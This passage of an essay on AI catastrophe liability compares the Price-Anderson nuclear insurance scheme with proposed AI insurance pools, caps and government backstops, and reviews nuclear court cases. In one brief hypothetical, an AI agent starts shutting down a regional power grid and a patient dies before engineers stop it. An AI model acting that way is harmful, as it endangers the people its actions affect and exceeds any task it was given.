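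A developer might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil conceded this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), and would set punitive damages highest for the kinds of accident whose prevention also reduces the risk of catastrophe. To apply this rule, courts would need to know which kinds of accident those are.

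Near-miss damages could coexist with a cap on catastrophe liability, because the accidents that trigger them are much smaller. But Congress would have to leave punitive damages available below the cap. A bill that capped liability for catastrophes and also banned punitive damages against AI developers would remove both incentives to be careful.

### What the nuclear cap is worth to reactor owners

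Economists have tried to measure how much the Price-Anderson cap saves reactor owners, which they call a subsidy. The size of the subsidy indicates how far the cap might weaken the incentive to be careful. If expected damage above the cap is $10 million a year per reactor, a precaution that halves the risk of the worst accidents prevents $5 million a year of harm that the owner would never have paid for.

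Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the expected damage above the cap. They did this by fitting a curve based on the premiums insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of how likely a worst-case accident was. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment published under the same title, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

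The Congressional Budget Office instead used engineering studies in *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008). It took accident probabilities from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia and estimated injuries and property damage using a study of the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million.

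| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, $560 million cap | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, $7 billion cap | $22 million |
| The same, after Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction | about $2 million to $6 million |
| Congressional Budget Office, $10 billion cap | $600,000 |

The higher caps explain part of the decline. Most of the rest comes from the methods, because nobody has good evidence about the rarest and worst accidents. It is hard to infer the odds of a $100 billion disaster from the premium for the first $160 million of damage. Anthony Heyes, who co-wrote the 1998 correction, later wrote in Regulation (2002) that both academic estimates were unreliable at best. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds, and Heyes thought no one there did.

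Engineering models avoid that assumption but can be far too optimistic, like the government's 1970s estimate of reactor incidents. The Congressional Budget Office's figures are also inconsistent. It expected three accidents costing $500 billion each in every 100 million years, which comes to $15,000 a year, not $600,000. At least one figure must be wrong, or the report left out a step. The office warned against treating the result as precise, and calculated that even a subsidy ten times larger would add only about 1% to the cost of electricity from a new plant.

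Heyes himself guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A large reactor generates roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy would be $40 million to $2.4 billion per reactor a year. Even the low end is well above Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million, which suggests a mistake in the units.

Economists also disagree about what reactor owners would pay if the Act did not exist. Geoffrey Rothwell, who co-wrote the 1990 paper, argued in 2002 that a nuclear company's liability would otherwise end at bankruptcy, so the Act gives the public more compensation than ordinary law would. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes his conclusion that the industry had received no direct subsidy. Heyes counted a subsidy in every quarter when owners did not have to insure the full risk. Both can be right,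 because Rothwell compares the Act with bankruptcy and Heyes compares it with full insurance.

None of these estimates shows how many accidents the cap has caused. In a 1990s Canadian court case over a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter testified that the cap made an accident more likely but could not say whether the increase was 13% or 35%. Heyes notes, as Burger did, that a reactor owner's own potential losses and its regulator also give it reasons to be careful. These incentives are weaker for an AI developer. It might lose customers after a catastrophe, but its data centres would probably survive, and it does not need a federal safety licence to operate.

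### Insurers as safety inspectors

American Nuclear Insurers does much of what an insurer must do to keep plant operators careful. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants it covers and adjusts each plant's premium based on the findings. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers, sells policies only to members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects and grades plants. NEIL uses those inspections in setting premiums. After one utility ignored its warnings, the institute forced out the chief executive and chief operating officer by taking the warnings to the company's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

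Trout, drawing on the work of Joseph Rees, calls this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself. Insurance's share of the credit is harder to judge. American Nuclear Insurers was already covering Three Mile Island when the reactor melted down. The institute and NEIL came afterwards, when the industry also faced a strong reaction from regulators and the public, so the effects of all three are hard to separate. NEIL also mainly insures the plants, not claims from the public, and owners would want to protect their plants under any liability law.

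Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites a study in which American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30% safer. Insurance also seems to have reduced large pollution accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks. But another study found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful, and insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made it worse. These results fit the condition in the $300 million example, that insurance helps when the insurer watches closely and rewards care. Insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into thousands of small ones.

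Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will do this well for AI. Their main comparison is with cyber insurance, where, by Trout's account, they found that insurers struggled to judge how secure an individual company was. Some also helped clients by hiring lawyers who kept damaging information about a breach hidden. That reduces claims without reducing harm, and could even increase harm if other companies never learn what went wrong.

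Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz earlier pointed out that an insurer may gain little from making its customers safer. If the insurer pays to develop a better safety practice, a competitor can offer the newly safer customers a lower premium and take their business. But they accept that mutuals and specialist insurers often reduce losses.

Trout replies that a single insurer for all the leading developers would not have to worry about competitors, and that strict liability would leave less to gain from legal manoeuvring. An insurer could also insist on particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step. These are good answers when everyone knows which precautions work. For a frontier model, an insurer might have to base premiums on crude measures such as the size of the business. Trout thinks this would still discourage developers from deploying models too widely.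 But such a premium would not encourage a developer to do the $300 million of safety work, because it would be the same either way. Trout also concedes that under a negligence rule, a single insurer might prefer to keep industry standards low, because a higher standard would expose more of its customers to claims.

An insurer's financial interest in safety is also limited to the most it could have to pay. If a $15 billion cap applied to the $500 billion catastrophe, the insurer, like the developer, would have no financial reason to worry about the other $485 billion. Comments in Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) argue that insurance probably will not make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless they are legally liable for it.

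### Whether rivals watch one another

Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that the industry pool gives a reactor owner no reason to consider the particular hazards of its own plant. This is accurate for the pool itself. The owner of one reactor pays at most $165.9 million, about 1% of the total, and owes the same whether the accident happens at its own plant or at someone else's. But the owner has other reasons to consider those hazards, because it would lose the plant in an accident and its own insurer adjusts its premium for safety.

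Suppose ten AI developers share the cost of a $100 billion pool equally, and one of them is considering $300 million of safety work. The work would save that developer $50 million and its nine rivals $450 million between them. The developer would not pay for it alone, although the group would gain $200 million. Each member therefore has an incentive to rely on the others' care, but also a reason to inspect them. Inspection is worthwhile only if the group can force a careless member to act, and each developer would rather have a rival pay for the inspectors.

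In 1975 Congress made reactor owners share losses from accidents, but Trout notes that they formed no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island in 1979. This is weak evidence that pools fail to make members watch one another, because four years is a short time and each reactor owed at most $5 million under the original rules. The owners finally acted because they feared that another accident would turn the public and regulators against the whole industry.

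Companies that share a reputation have a reason to prevent accidents, but also to keep the causes from becoming public. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details began to emerge about both companies' practices. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

AI developers would find it harder to police one another than the utilities did. Most utilities had a local monopoly and could show their methods to a company in another state without losing customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff, and antitrust law limits how far they can cooperate. They have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling the nuclear institute.

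A pool could reduce the temptation to rely on others by making the company that caused the accident pay a larger share. In the ten-developer example, the safety work would pay for itself only if that company bore at least $60 billion of the $100 billion. A pool could instead charge riskier members more in advance, but it would need knowledge of each developer's safety that insurers lack. The simplest arrangement is a flat charge, like the per-barrel tax that finances the federal oil spill fund. Trout expects this kind of fund to harm safety the most, because a careless company pays the same rate as a careful one.

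## Proposed AI versions of the scheme

Eight published designs adapt parts of Price-Anderson to AI. Most include its layers of insurance and shared payments, but only one firmly recommends capping what the developer owes. This is mostly good for people with ordinary claims, because a pool or backstop without a cap does not by itself take anything away from them. The designs differ most on what triggers the scheme and who pays when a developer runs out of money.

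### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

In 2024, Trout, an independent researcher, proposed the closest copy of the nuclear scheme. Its trigger is a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have caused one. A statute might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer's compulsory insurance would pay first. Developers would not share a pool, although Trout expects insurers would have to combine their capacity to offer enough cover. The cap would be well above what the developer could pay alone, but Trout does not set a figure.

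The developer would bear strict and exclusive liability, so a power company that used the model would owe nothing. Trout reasons that the developer can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost, especially as AI systems act with less human direction. The government would deal with losses too large for any insurer. Smaller harms would stay outside the scheme, under existing law.

But the trigger could still cover some small claims, because it includes near misses. Suppose an AI agent starts shutting down a regional power grid and engineers stop it after ten minutes, but one patient dies at home when a ventilator loses power. The family's claim is no larger than any other wrongful-death claim, yet the event might well qualify as a Critical AI Occurrence. On balance this version would probably help the family, because they would no longer have to prove carelessness and the cap would be far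 above anything they could win. They would lose the right to sue the power company, but that would matter little if the developer was properly insured.

Trout wants the insurance to be compulsory partly because the fastest-growing developers may be those that most underestimate the risk. An optimistic founder can ignore a 1% chance of ruin but would still have to pay this year's premium.

By December 2025 Trout had worked out the details of such a requirement and supported the cap much less strongly. The paper compares two versions. In the weaker one, many developers and business users must carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, but insurers may exclude some risks. Trout predicts that insurers would then exclude catastrophes. The largest companies would buy their cover from captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so no outsider would have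 money at stake in their safety.

Trout's preferred version applies only to a few frontier developers and only to catastrophes that the law names. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an independent insurer with a high credit rating. The insurer could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons. Trout deliberately leaves out routine harms because a company whose product injures its own customers already stands to lose sales. A cap and exclusive liability are optional in this version. Both would lower premiums, but Trout accepts that a cap might make developers less careful.

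Insurers would not sell this much cover willingly. Trout expects, from conversations with insurers, that a policy of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of its limit each year, and that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. The government should therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer like the reactor owners' NEIL. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies set up a joint underwriting association, in which they share a risk that none of them wants.

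A new mutual would not have much money at first. If five developers each paid 10% for $2 billion of cover, the mutual would collect:

5 × 10% × $2 billion = $1 billion a year

The mutual would need two years without a claim before its premiums could cover one full loss. Until then, its members would have to put in capital or the mutual would have to buy reinsurance. Its premiums should eventually be lower than a commercial insurer's, since a mutual returns any surplus to its members.

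*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues for a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. The paper objects that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. This reasonably describes how the Character.AI cases ended.

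All three work for AIUC, which could expect business from a compulsory scheme. Trout has disclosed completing the earlier research before joining AIUC and without its funding. A separate weakness of the proposed mutual is that its members would choose their own inspectors, and a mutual of five fierce competitors may find it hard to discipline any one of them.

### Sharing the excess without a cap

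Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would leave the developer's liability unlimited and make its rivals pay any damages it cannot. The rivals would pay only after a catastrophe had exhausted the responsible firm's ability to pay. They would then owe the whole remainder, so the pool would have no fixed size. Friedman does not call for exclusive liability and would leave the courts to decide who is liable under existing law. The government would set each firm's share but would not contribute money. The scheme would not change how routine claims are handled.

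This is modeled on the state guaranty fund. When an insurance company fails, the other insurers in the state pay its customers' claims. Friedman was a law student when the proposal appeared and had been a summer fellow at the Institute for Law & AI.

Suppose five developers have $50 billion each and one of them causes a $500 billion catastrophe. It pays its $50 billion and fails. The other four owe the remaining $450 billion. If they share it equally, each owes $112.5 billion, more than twice what it has, so they fail too. The victims receive $250 billion, five times what they would get under ordinary law, and the country loses all five of its leading AI companies. This threat would give each developer a strong reason to watch the others, but it would also give all five a reason to lobby for a cap.

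Friedman would base each firm's share on its riskiness, so that safer firms pay less. The proposed formula counts computing power, model size and AI revenue, which measure how big a firm is rather than how careful it is. The $300 million of safety work in the earlier example would therefore not lower the developer's share. To reward that work, the formula would have to include audit results or something similar.

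Waiting until the responsible firm is bankrupt before making other firms pay also has risks. Friedman points out that the firm might be close to an important advance in safety, or that a less scrupulous company might buy its assets and hire its staff. The law could instead require the other firms to pay once damages passed a fixed sum, or when an official decided that they should. Friedman suggests treating their payments as loans that the responsible firm would have to repay over time.

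Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* suggests that AI developers could cooperate on safety even though they compete hard. It cites the largest American law firms, which compete for clients but have formed mutuals to insure one another against malpractice claims. The precedent is encouraging, though a malpractice claim against one law firm seldom threatens the others. Friedman would also give AI developers an antitrust exemption so that they could agree on safety practices.

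### Public money behind the industry's

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, which would pay first. An industry-run pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the rare extreme ones. The abstract does not give a size for the pool or mention a cap or exclusive liability. The precedents include Price-Anderson, crop insurance and flood insurance.

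Stetler's pool would pay claims regularly, whereas the nuclear pool exists for disasters and has never had to pay. It might help a family with a good claim against a start-up that had run out of money. But developers would also pay for one another's everyday failures. If lawsuits cost one careless developer $500 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, the careless one would pay only $100 million. The pool could avoid this by charging each member according to its past claims, which is easier for frequent losses than for catastrophes. Stetler also argues that federal reinsurance would help the government notice new threats earlier.

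Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* would cover even more ordinary claims. Its examples of what the insurance might cover are health-care software and autonomous vehicles, so a payout does not seem to require a catastrophe. The article includes a pricing model and a system of oversight. Its abstract does not specify who pays first, how large any pool would be, or whether liability would be capped or exclusive. For a patient injured by faulty medical software, the most important question is whether the insurance would add a source of money or replace the right to sue, as the vaccine fund partly does.

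The July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues sets out several options instead of one plan, and calls its discussion of catastrophes preliminary. A "societal-scale" loss, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, would trigger the scheme. Private insurers would pay first, followed by a mutual of frontier developers and then the government. The report estimates that private markets could just about bear a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars. The ordinary insurance market would handle routine losses such as leaked customer data or bad financial advice.

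The report does not recommend an overall cap, but it discusses strict and exclusive liability for certain catastrophes and whether to limit or bar punitive damages. Gabriel Weil, one of its 37 authors, wants punitive damages to be larger instead. In return for its promise, the government could demand premiums and security measures. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce. The report notes that Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest net income, though its upper layers remain untested.

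Many of the people who wrote the report have something to gain. Insurers and brokers would profit from compulsory insurance, and OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff also contributed, would benefit if taxpayers took on part of their risk. The report says that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by anyone's employer.

CSIS turned these ideas into a recommendation to Congress in September 2026. Its trigger would have three parts: a defined kind of model failure, a minimum total loss and an official with the power to certify the event. CSIS wants all three written down in advance to avoid a dispute like the one that followed the NotPetya cyberattack. The drugmaker Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and the dispute over roughly $1.4 billion lasted until a settlement in January 2024.

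Under this plan, private insurance would pay first, up to about $500 million, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions and then the federal government. CSIS credits both figures to Trout and colleagues, who describe the proportions of their diagram as illustrative, so neither figure should be taken as a calculation of how much cover AI would require. The plan does not mention a liability cap or exclusive liability.

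CSIS proposes introducing the backstop in stages. Congress would prepare it now but first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers refuse to cover. CSIS argues that if private insurance develops well, the backstop would never be used and would cost nothing. An unused backstop would pay out nothing, but a free guarantee could still create the moral hazard that CSIS sees in the terrorism programme.

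The backstop would not affect routine claims, but another recommendation in the same paper might. CSIS wants governments to license private bodies that verify the safety of AI systems. Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS research, developed this idea. CSIS treats an Ohio bill as the fullest version of it. Under the bill, courts would presume that a verified company was not liable for the kinds of harm covered by the verification. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or concealed serious risks. If the bill passed, an injured person could lose far more compensation under it than under a catastrophe cap of several billion dollars. It was still in committee in August 2026.

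### A government fee for each training run

In the designs so far, the government pays last or not at all. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) would make it the insurer from the start. Every developer training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee before each training run. If a disaster occurred of a kind the government had named in advance, the government would cover the damages the developer owed. The fees would fund safety research and other public programmes rather than an industry pool, so taxpayers would presumably pay for the victims' compensation. The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable. The paper does not discuss a cap or routine claims.

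The fee is meant to make developers careful, and would roughly equal the expected damage. For the model with a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, it would be:

1% × $500 billion = $5 billion

If the $300 million of safety work cut the chance to 0.5%, the fee would fall to $2.5 billion. The developer would save as much as society does, even though it could never have paid for the catastrophe. The US government used to charge reactor owners an indemnity fee, but the fee depended only on the plant's maximum power, so, as Trout notes, an owner could reduce it by building a smaller reactor but not by running one more safely.

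Trout would estimate the 1% by surveying independent experts and the developers each year, and paying them for good answers under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert would give an opinion and predict what the others would say. If 30% of the experts say that a certain model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but on average they had predicted that only 20% would, that answer is surprisingly common and everyone who gave it earns a bonus. People usually expect their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be, so an honest answer has the best chance of earning the bonus.

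Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout proposes ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, ensuring that most of the experts have no financial interest, and imposing heavy fines for collusion. Experts may well say what they believe under this method, but their beliefs could still be wrong. If the true chance of disaster were 0.1%, a fee based on 1% would be $4.5 billion too high. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

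Part of the fees would go back to the industry through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. If five developers each gave $10 million to a safety project, the project would receive:

(5 × √$10 million)² = $250 million

The government would add $200 million to the developers' $50 million. If a single developer gave the whole $50 million, the government would add nothing. The formula is intended to pay for research that helps every developer but that none would fund alone.

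Trout's argument for the fee also covers human extinction, which no government could compensate for. For that risk, the programme would work purely as a tax on risk. Like Price-Anderson, the programme would have an expiry date or some way of shifting more of the risk to private companies over time.

### The eight designs compared

In the table, "silent" means that a proposal does not address the point. A dash marks something that the article's abstract leaves open.

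| Design | Trigger | Who pays first | Industry pool | Cap | Exclusive liability | Government's role | Routine claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical AI Occurrences | catastrophe or near miss | developer's insurer | none | yes, no figure | yes | covers uninsurable losses | outside the scheme |
| Mutual insurer | named catastrophes | the mutual | members' premiums, for cover of $2 billion or more each | optional | optional | requires the insurance | outside the scheme |
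| Shared residual liability | damages one firm cannot pay | responsible firm | the whole excess | none | left to existing law | sets each firm's share | left to existing law |
| Three-tier reinsurance | – | private insurer | for recurring losses, size – | – | – | reinsures extreme losses | pool helps pay |
| Government-backed insurance | includes health care and vehicles | – | – | – | – | backs the insurance | apparently included |
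| July 2026 report | societal-scale loss | private insurers | mutual, no fixed size | no overall cap | possible | pays above private layers | ordinary insurance |
| Staged backstop | certified model failure | private insurers | low tens of billions | silent | silent | pays above the pool | outside the backstop |
| Government indemnity | disasters named in advance | government | none | silent | yes | charges fees and pays damages | silent |

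### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

The nuclear pool can raise $15.8 billion because it collects from 95 reactors. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If five of them each paid the largest premium that a reactor can owe, they would raise:

5 × $165.9 million = $830 million

This is about 5% of the nuclear pool. To match it, each developer would have to contribute:

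$15.8 billion ÷ 5 = $3.2 billion

That is a lot of money, but a company with twenty reactors could already owe at least that much. Each developer would pay about $450 million a year if its share were spread over seven years, as the nuclear premiums would be. OpenAI took in more than twenty times that in the third quarter of 2026, although it made a large loss.

The harder problem is that $15.8 billion would pay only about 3% of the losses in a $500 billion catastrophe. A $100 billion pool would need $20 billion from each of the five companies, the sum that Trout thought could bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025. Adding smaller companies would barely help, since fifty start-ups contributing $20 million each would add only $1 billion.

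Unequal shares would make the pool easier to afford but more fragile. If Google paid half of the pool because it had half of the contributors' combined money, the pool would depend mainly on one company. The nuclear pool, by comparison, loses about 1% of its money when it loses one reactor.

### When several contributors fail together

Developers would owe a retrospective premium after an AI catastrophe, when they might struggle to pay it. Customers might stop using similar models, and regulators might suspend them. According to AI Frontiers, an event large enough to count as a catastrophe would also cause AI share prices to fall sharply. Unprofitable developers depend on investors to pay their bills, so several could fail within months even if only one had caused harm.

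The table shows what happens to a $15.8 billion pool as its five members fail. In the middle column, the remaining members owe only their original shares. In the last column, they must also cover the failed members' shares.

| Developers still able to pay | Money collected from original shares | Bill for each survivor if they fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $15.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 4 | $12.6 billion | $3.9 billion |
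| 3 | $9.5 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 2 | $6.3 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 1 | $3.2 billion | $15.8 billion |

The case in the top row is unlikely, because the developer that caused the catastrophe would probably be bankrupt before anyone called on the pool. If two others also went bankrupt, victims would receive 40 cents for every dollar promised. Making the two survivors cover the shortfall would more than double their bills and might bankrupt them too.

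Congress could reduce this risk by collecting the money in advance. Five developers paying $315 million a year each could build up the full amount in ten years, not counting interest. The fund would have to avoid investing in AI companies, whose shares would fall just when it needed to sell them. Its main weakness is that it would fill slowly, and it would hold only $4.7 billion if a catastrophe happened after three years. A letter of credit would be quicker to arrange. A bank would promise to pay if the developer could not, but it would charge for the promise and might not offer $3 billion to a company with no profits.

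Catastrophe bonds solve the same problem on a smaller scale. Investors deposit money when they buy the bond, so it is available even if every developer has failed. They earn a high return unless a defined disaster occurs, in which case they lose some or all of their deposit. AI Frontiers estimates that investors would want 10% to 14% a year, so five developers each paying $10 million a year could support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. This could perhaps grow to several billion dollars within years, but Trout and colleagues note that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance.

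Only the government could plausibly lend the rest. With two developers left, it would have to advance about $9.5 billion and recover it from the industry over many years, much as Japan did after Fukushima. An AI statute with a cap would need a guarantee at least as strong as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to cover the payments of an owner that defaults. Otherwise victims would give up their claims above the cap in return for a fund that might hold less than half the promised money.

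### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

After a serious reactor accident, everyone knows where it happened and who owns the plant. With AI, it may be hard to tell whose product caused the damage. Suppose criminals use one company's model to find a flaw in a bank's software, a second company's model to write the attack, and a third company's agent to carry it out. Exclusive liability simplifies matters once somebody has chosen the responsible developer, but it does not help anyone make that choice. Investigators would need detailed records and access to the models, which developers guard as trade secrets. Trout accepts that insurance backed by tort law will always work poorly when the harm is diffuse or the chain of causes is unclear.

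A scheme could pay out whenever AI losses across the industry passed a set total. AI Frontiers discusses this kind of trigger for catastrophe bonds. Payment would come sooner than if a court had to assign blame first, but careful developers would pay for careless ones, and someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused.

Deliberate misuse is a second difference. A nuclear insurer that covers sabotage can inspect the fences and the guards, but an AI developer may have millions of users whom neither it nor its insurer has met. In November 2025, Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its Claude model against dozens of targets, with the model carrying out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always find criminal misuse difficult to price or control.

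Misuse is also where capped strict liability could help victims most. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer can argue, as OpenAI does in the Florida State University case, that it had no way of knowing what the criminal planned. If that argument succeeds, the victims can sue only the criminal, who probably has no money. Under Trout's 2024 plan, the victims of a large enough attack could recover from the developer's insurer without proving that anyone at the company had been careless. They would be better off with this capped claim than with an unlimited claim they were likely to lose.

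Open-weight models fit the nuclear scheme badly. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer cannot see what users do with it or take it back after an accident, and users can remove its safeguards. If the original developer were exclusively liable, it would pay for harm caused by strangers' changes. If the person who changed the model were liable instead, victims might have to sue a hobbyist who could not afford to compensate them. Friedman's formula counts revenue from AI, so a company that gave away a powerful model could owe less than its risk would justify. Under a fee on computing power, the developer would at least owe something when it trained the model.

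Foreign developers may not pay. A reactor owner that defaults can lose its licence, but a foreign AI company with no American office or property could ignore the bill. If its model caused $10 billion of damage in the United States, either American developers would pay for a rival that had never contributed, or the pool would exclude the event and pay the victims nothing. Congress could charge the American cloud company that hosted the model, but this would not work for downloaded copies.

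The premiums look like a small disadvantage for the largest American developers. At a rate of 10% a year, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million, or about half a percent of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue. American developers would no doubt complain about the disadvantage, and a smaller one competing with a free foreign model would have a better case.

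## Whether a catastrophe cap would reach routine injuries

As written, most of these designs don't cover ordinary injury claims. Congress also wrote the Price-Anderson Act for disasters, but federal courts have since applied it to claims involving a pipefitter who felt warm at work and a scientist who died of brain cancer after years of very small radiation doses in a laboratory. Neither case involved an accident, and both claims were far below the cap.

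The nuclear cap has never reduced anybody's award, but the act's other rules have taken away the choice of a state court from people with small radiation claims and, in much of the country, the right to rely on their state's safety standards. Some have lost their whole claim as a result. Similar rules for AI could hurt an ordinary claimant far more than a cap of several billion dollars would.

### A trigger with no minimum size

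James O'Conner was working at a Commonwealth Edison nuclear plant in October 1983 when he felt warm and came to believe he had received too much radiation. The instruments he wore recorded a dose of 0.045 rem. About ten months later a doctor diagnosed cataracts and blamed radiation, and O'Conner sued in an Illinois state court. Judge Ripple recounts in *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison Company* (1994) that Congress amended Price-Anderson shortly before the trial, which allowed the companies to move the case to federal court. O'Conner objected that Congress had written the amendments for Three Mile Island, not for people like him. He lost that argument because the amendments covered a "nuclear incident" of any size.

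*Estate of Jeffrey H. Ware v. Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania* (Ambro, 2017) applied the Price-Anderson Act to a claim over one researcher's death. Ware was a neuroscientist who exposed mice and rats to radiation to learn how it affects astronauts. He died of a rare brain cancer at 47, and his widow, Barbara Boyer, sued the university in state court for failing to protect him. The university moved the case to federal court under the Act. Boyer argued that the Act was about power plants and weapons factories, and the trial judge agreed that "nuclear incident" was a peculiar name for an injury to a researcher on a university campus. Judge Ambro held that the term still applied, because the Act covers "any occurrence" in which certain nuclear materials cause illness or death and has a section on universities.

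The University of Pennsylvania had no indemnity agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so Boyer faced the Act's restrictions without the public money that is supposed to come with them. Benton reached a similar result in *In re Cotter Corporation* (2022), where residents alleged that nuclear waste had leaked into Coldwater Creek near St. Louis and harmed their health and property. Benton held that the Act applied even if the company had neither a licence nor an indemnity agreement. The ruling decided which court would hear the case and left open whether the residents should win.

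The law firm Pillsbury notes that in *Matthews* (2021), another federal appeals court treated continuing, gradual releases of radioactive material as nuclear incidents, even though the plaintiff had not alleged a nuclear incident.

If Congress copied this definition and gave federal courts every claim over "any occurrence" in which an AI model causes injury or death, the law would cover a disaster in 10,000 hospitals. It would also cover a child who gets an adult dose because of badly tested software, and all the chatbot suits now in San Francisco. Moving to federal court would not necessarily reduce what a family recovers, and some of the current plaintiffs chose to sue there, but the scheme's other rules would also apply.

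### Failing to prove a catastrophe

A family that claimed under a catastrophe law but failed to show that its case was part of a catastrophe might have no ordinary claim left. Something similar happened to the neighbours of Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver. They sued the operators, Dow and Rockwell, after the FBI raided the plant in 1989 and found that workers had mishandled radioactive waste for years.

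The case took fifteen years to reach a jury, which found for the neighbours. With punitive damages and interest, the judgment came to $926 million. In 2010 an appeals court overturned the judgment because the trial judge had defined "nuclear incident" too loosely. It held that the neighbours had to show physical damage to their land or the loss of a particular use of it, not just a fall in its price.

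The neighbours then gave up on Price-Anderson and asked for judgment under Colorado's nuisance law, since the same jury had also found a nuisance. Dow and Rockwell argued that anyone who alleges a nuclear incident and fails to prove it should get nothing, even under state law. The trial judge agreed, but Gorsuch (2015), now a Supreme Court justice and then on the federal appeals court for Colorado and neighbouring states, disagreed in *Cook, et al v. Rockwell International, et al*.

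One of his two reasons was that the companies had raised the argument too late. The other, which matters more for AI, was that he found nothing in the Act that expressly abolished state claims for lesser harms, and he thought it unlikely that Congress would guarantee payment for large injuries while forbidding it for small ones. On the companies' reading, people hurt in an exact repeat of Three Mile Island might recover nothing, because that accident does not seem to have caused the kind of injury the Act requires. He also pointed out that the $926 million was 7.29% of the cap that then applied to federal contractors, so the claims did not raise the problem the cap was meant to solve.

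Other courts have been less generous to plaintiffs. When workers claimed that contact with radioactive material was itself a wrong, the Fifth Circuit held that their claims arose under federal law, although they derived from Texas law. According to Gorsuch, the majority then ruled for the employer because separate state claims would get around the federal scheme. American Nuclear Insurers urged the Supreme Court to review Gorsuch's ruling and warned that an exception for "lesser occurrences" would undermine Price-Anderson.

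An AI law could avoid this dispute with one sentence stating that a person whose injury falls outside the scheme keeps every claim they would otherwise have had. Without that sentence, a family would take a serious risk by asking for the scheme's benefits.

### Obeying the rules as a complete defence

In an ordinary lawsuit, a company can tell the jury that it followed federal safety rules, but the jury can still find it careless. O'Conner argued that this was the law in Illinois. The state's highest court had allowed people to sue over railway cars that met federal regulations, reasoning that a stricter state standard could apply.

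Judge Ripple held that nuclear safety was different. He thought Illinois courts would adopt the federal dose limit themselves, but that even if they didn't, federal regulations had to be the "sole measure" of the companies' duty to O'Conner. The limit at the time was 12 rem a year, more than 250 times the dose his instruments had recorded. O'Conner would very probably have lost without this rule, because all the experts agreed that it takes at least 200 rem to cause cataracts and the trial judge excluded his doctor's opinion. But the rule also applies to people with stronger evidence.

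Boyer's case provides limited support for the rule. Her husband received 0.075 rem over sixteen years, an average of about a thousandth of the annual limit each year, and she accepted that a dose this low ruled out any claim under the Act. Judge Ambro noted in a footnote that neither side had cited a legal source for that assumption, and did not decide whether it was right. Boyer had also produced no expert reports and had not opposed the university's motions for judgment, so she lost even her malpractice claims, which were unrelated to Price-Anderson.

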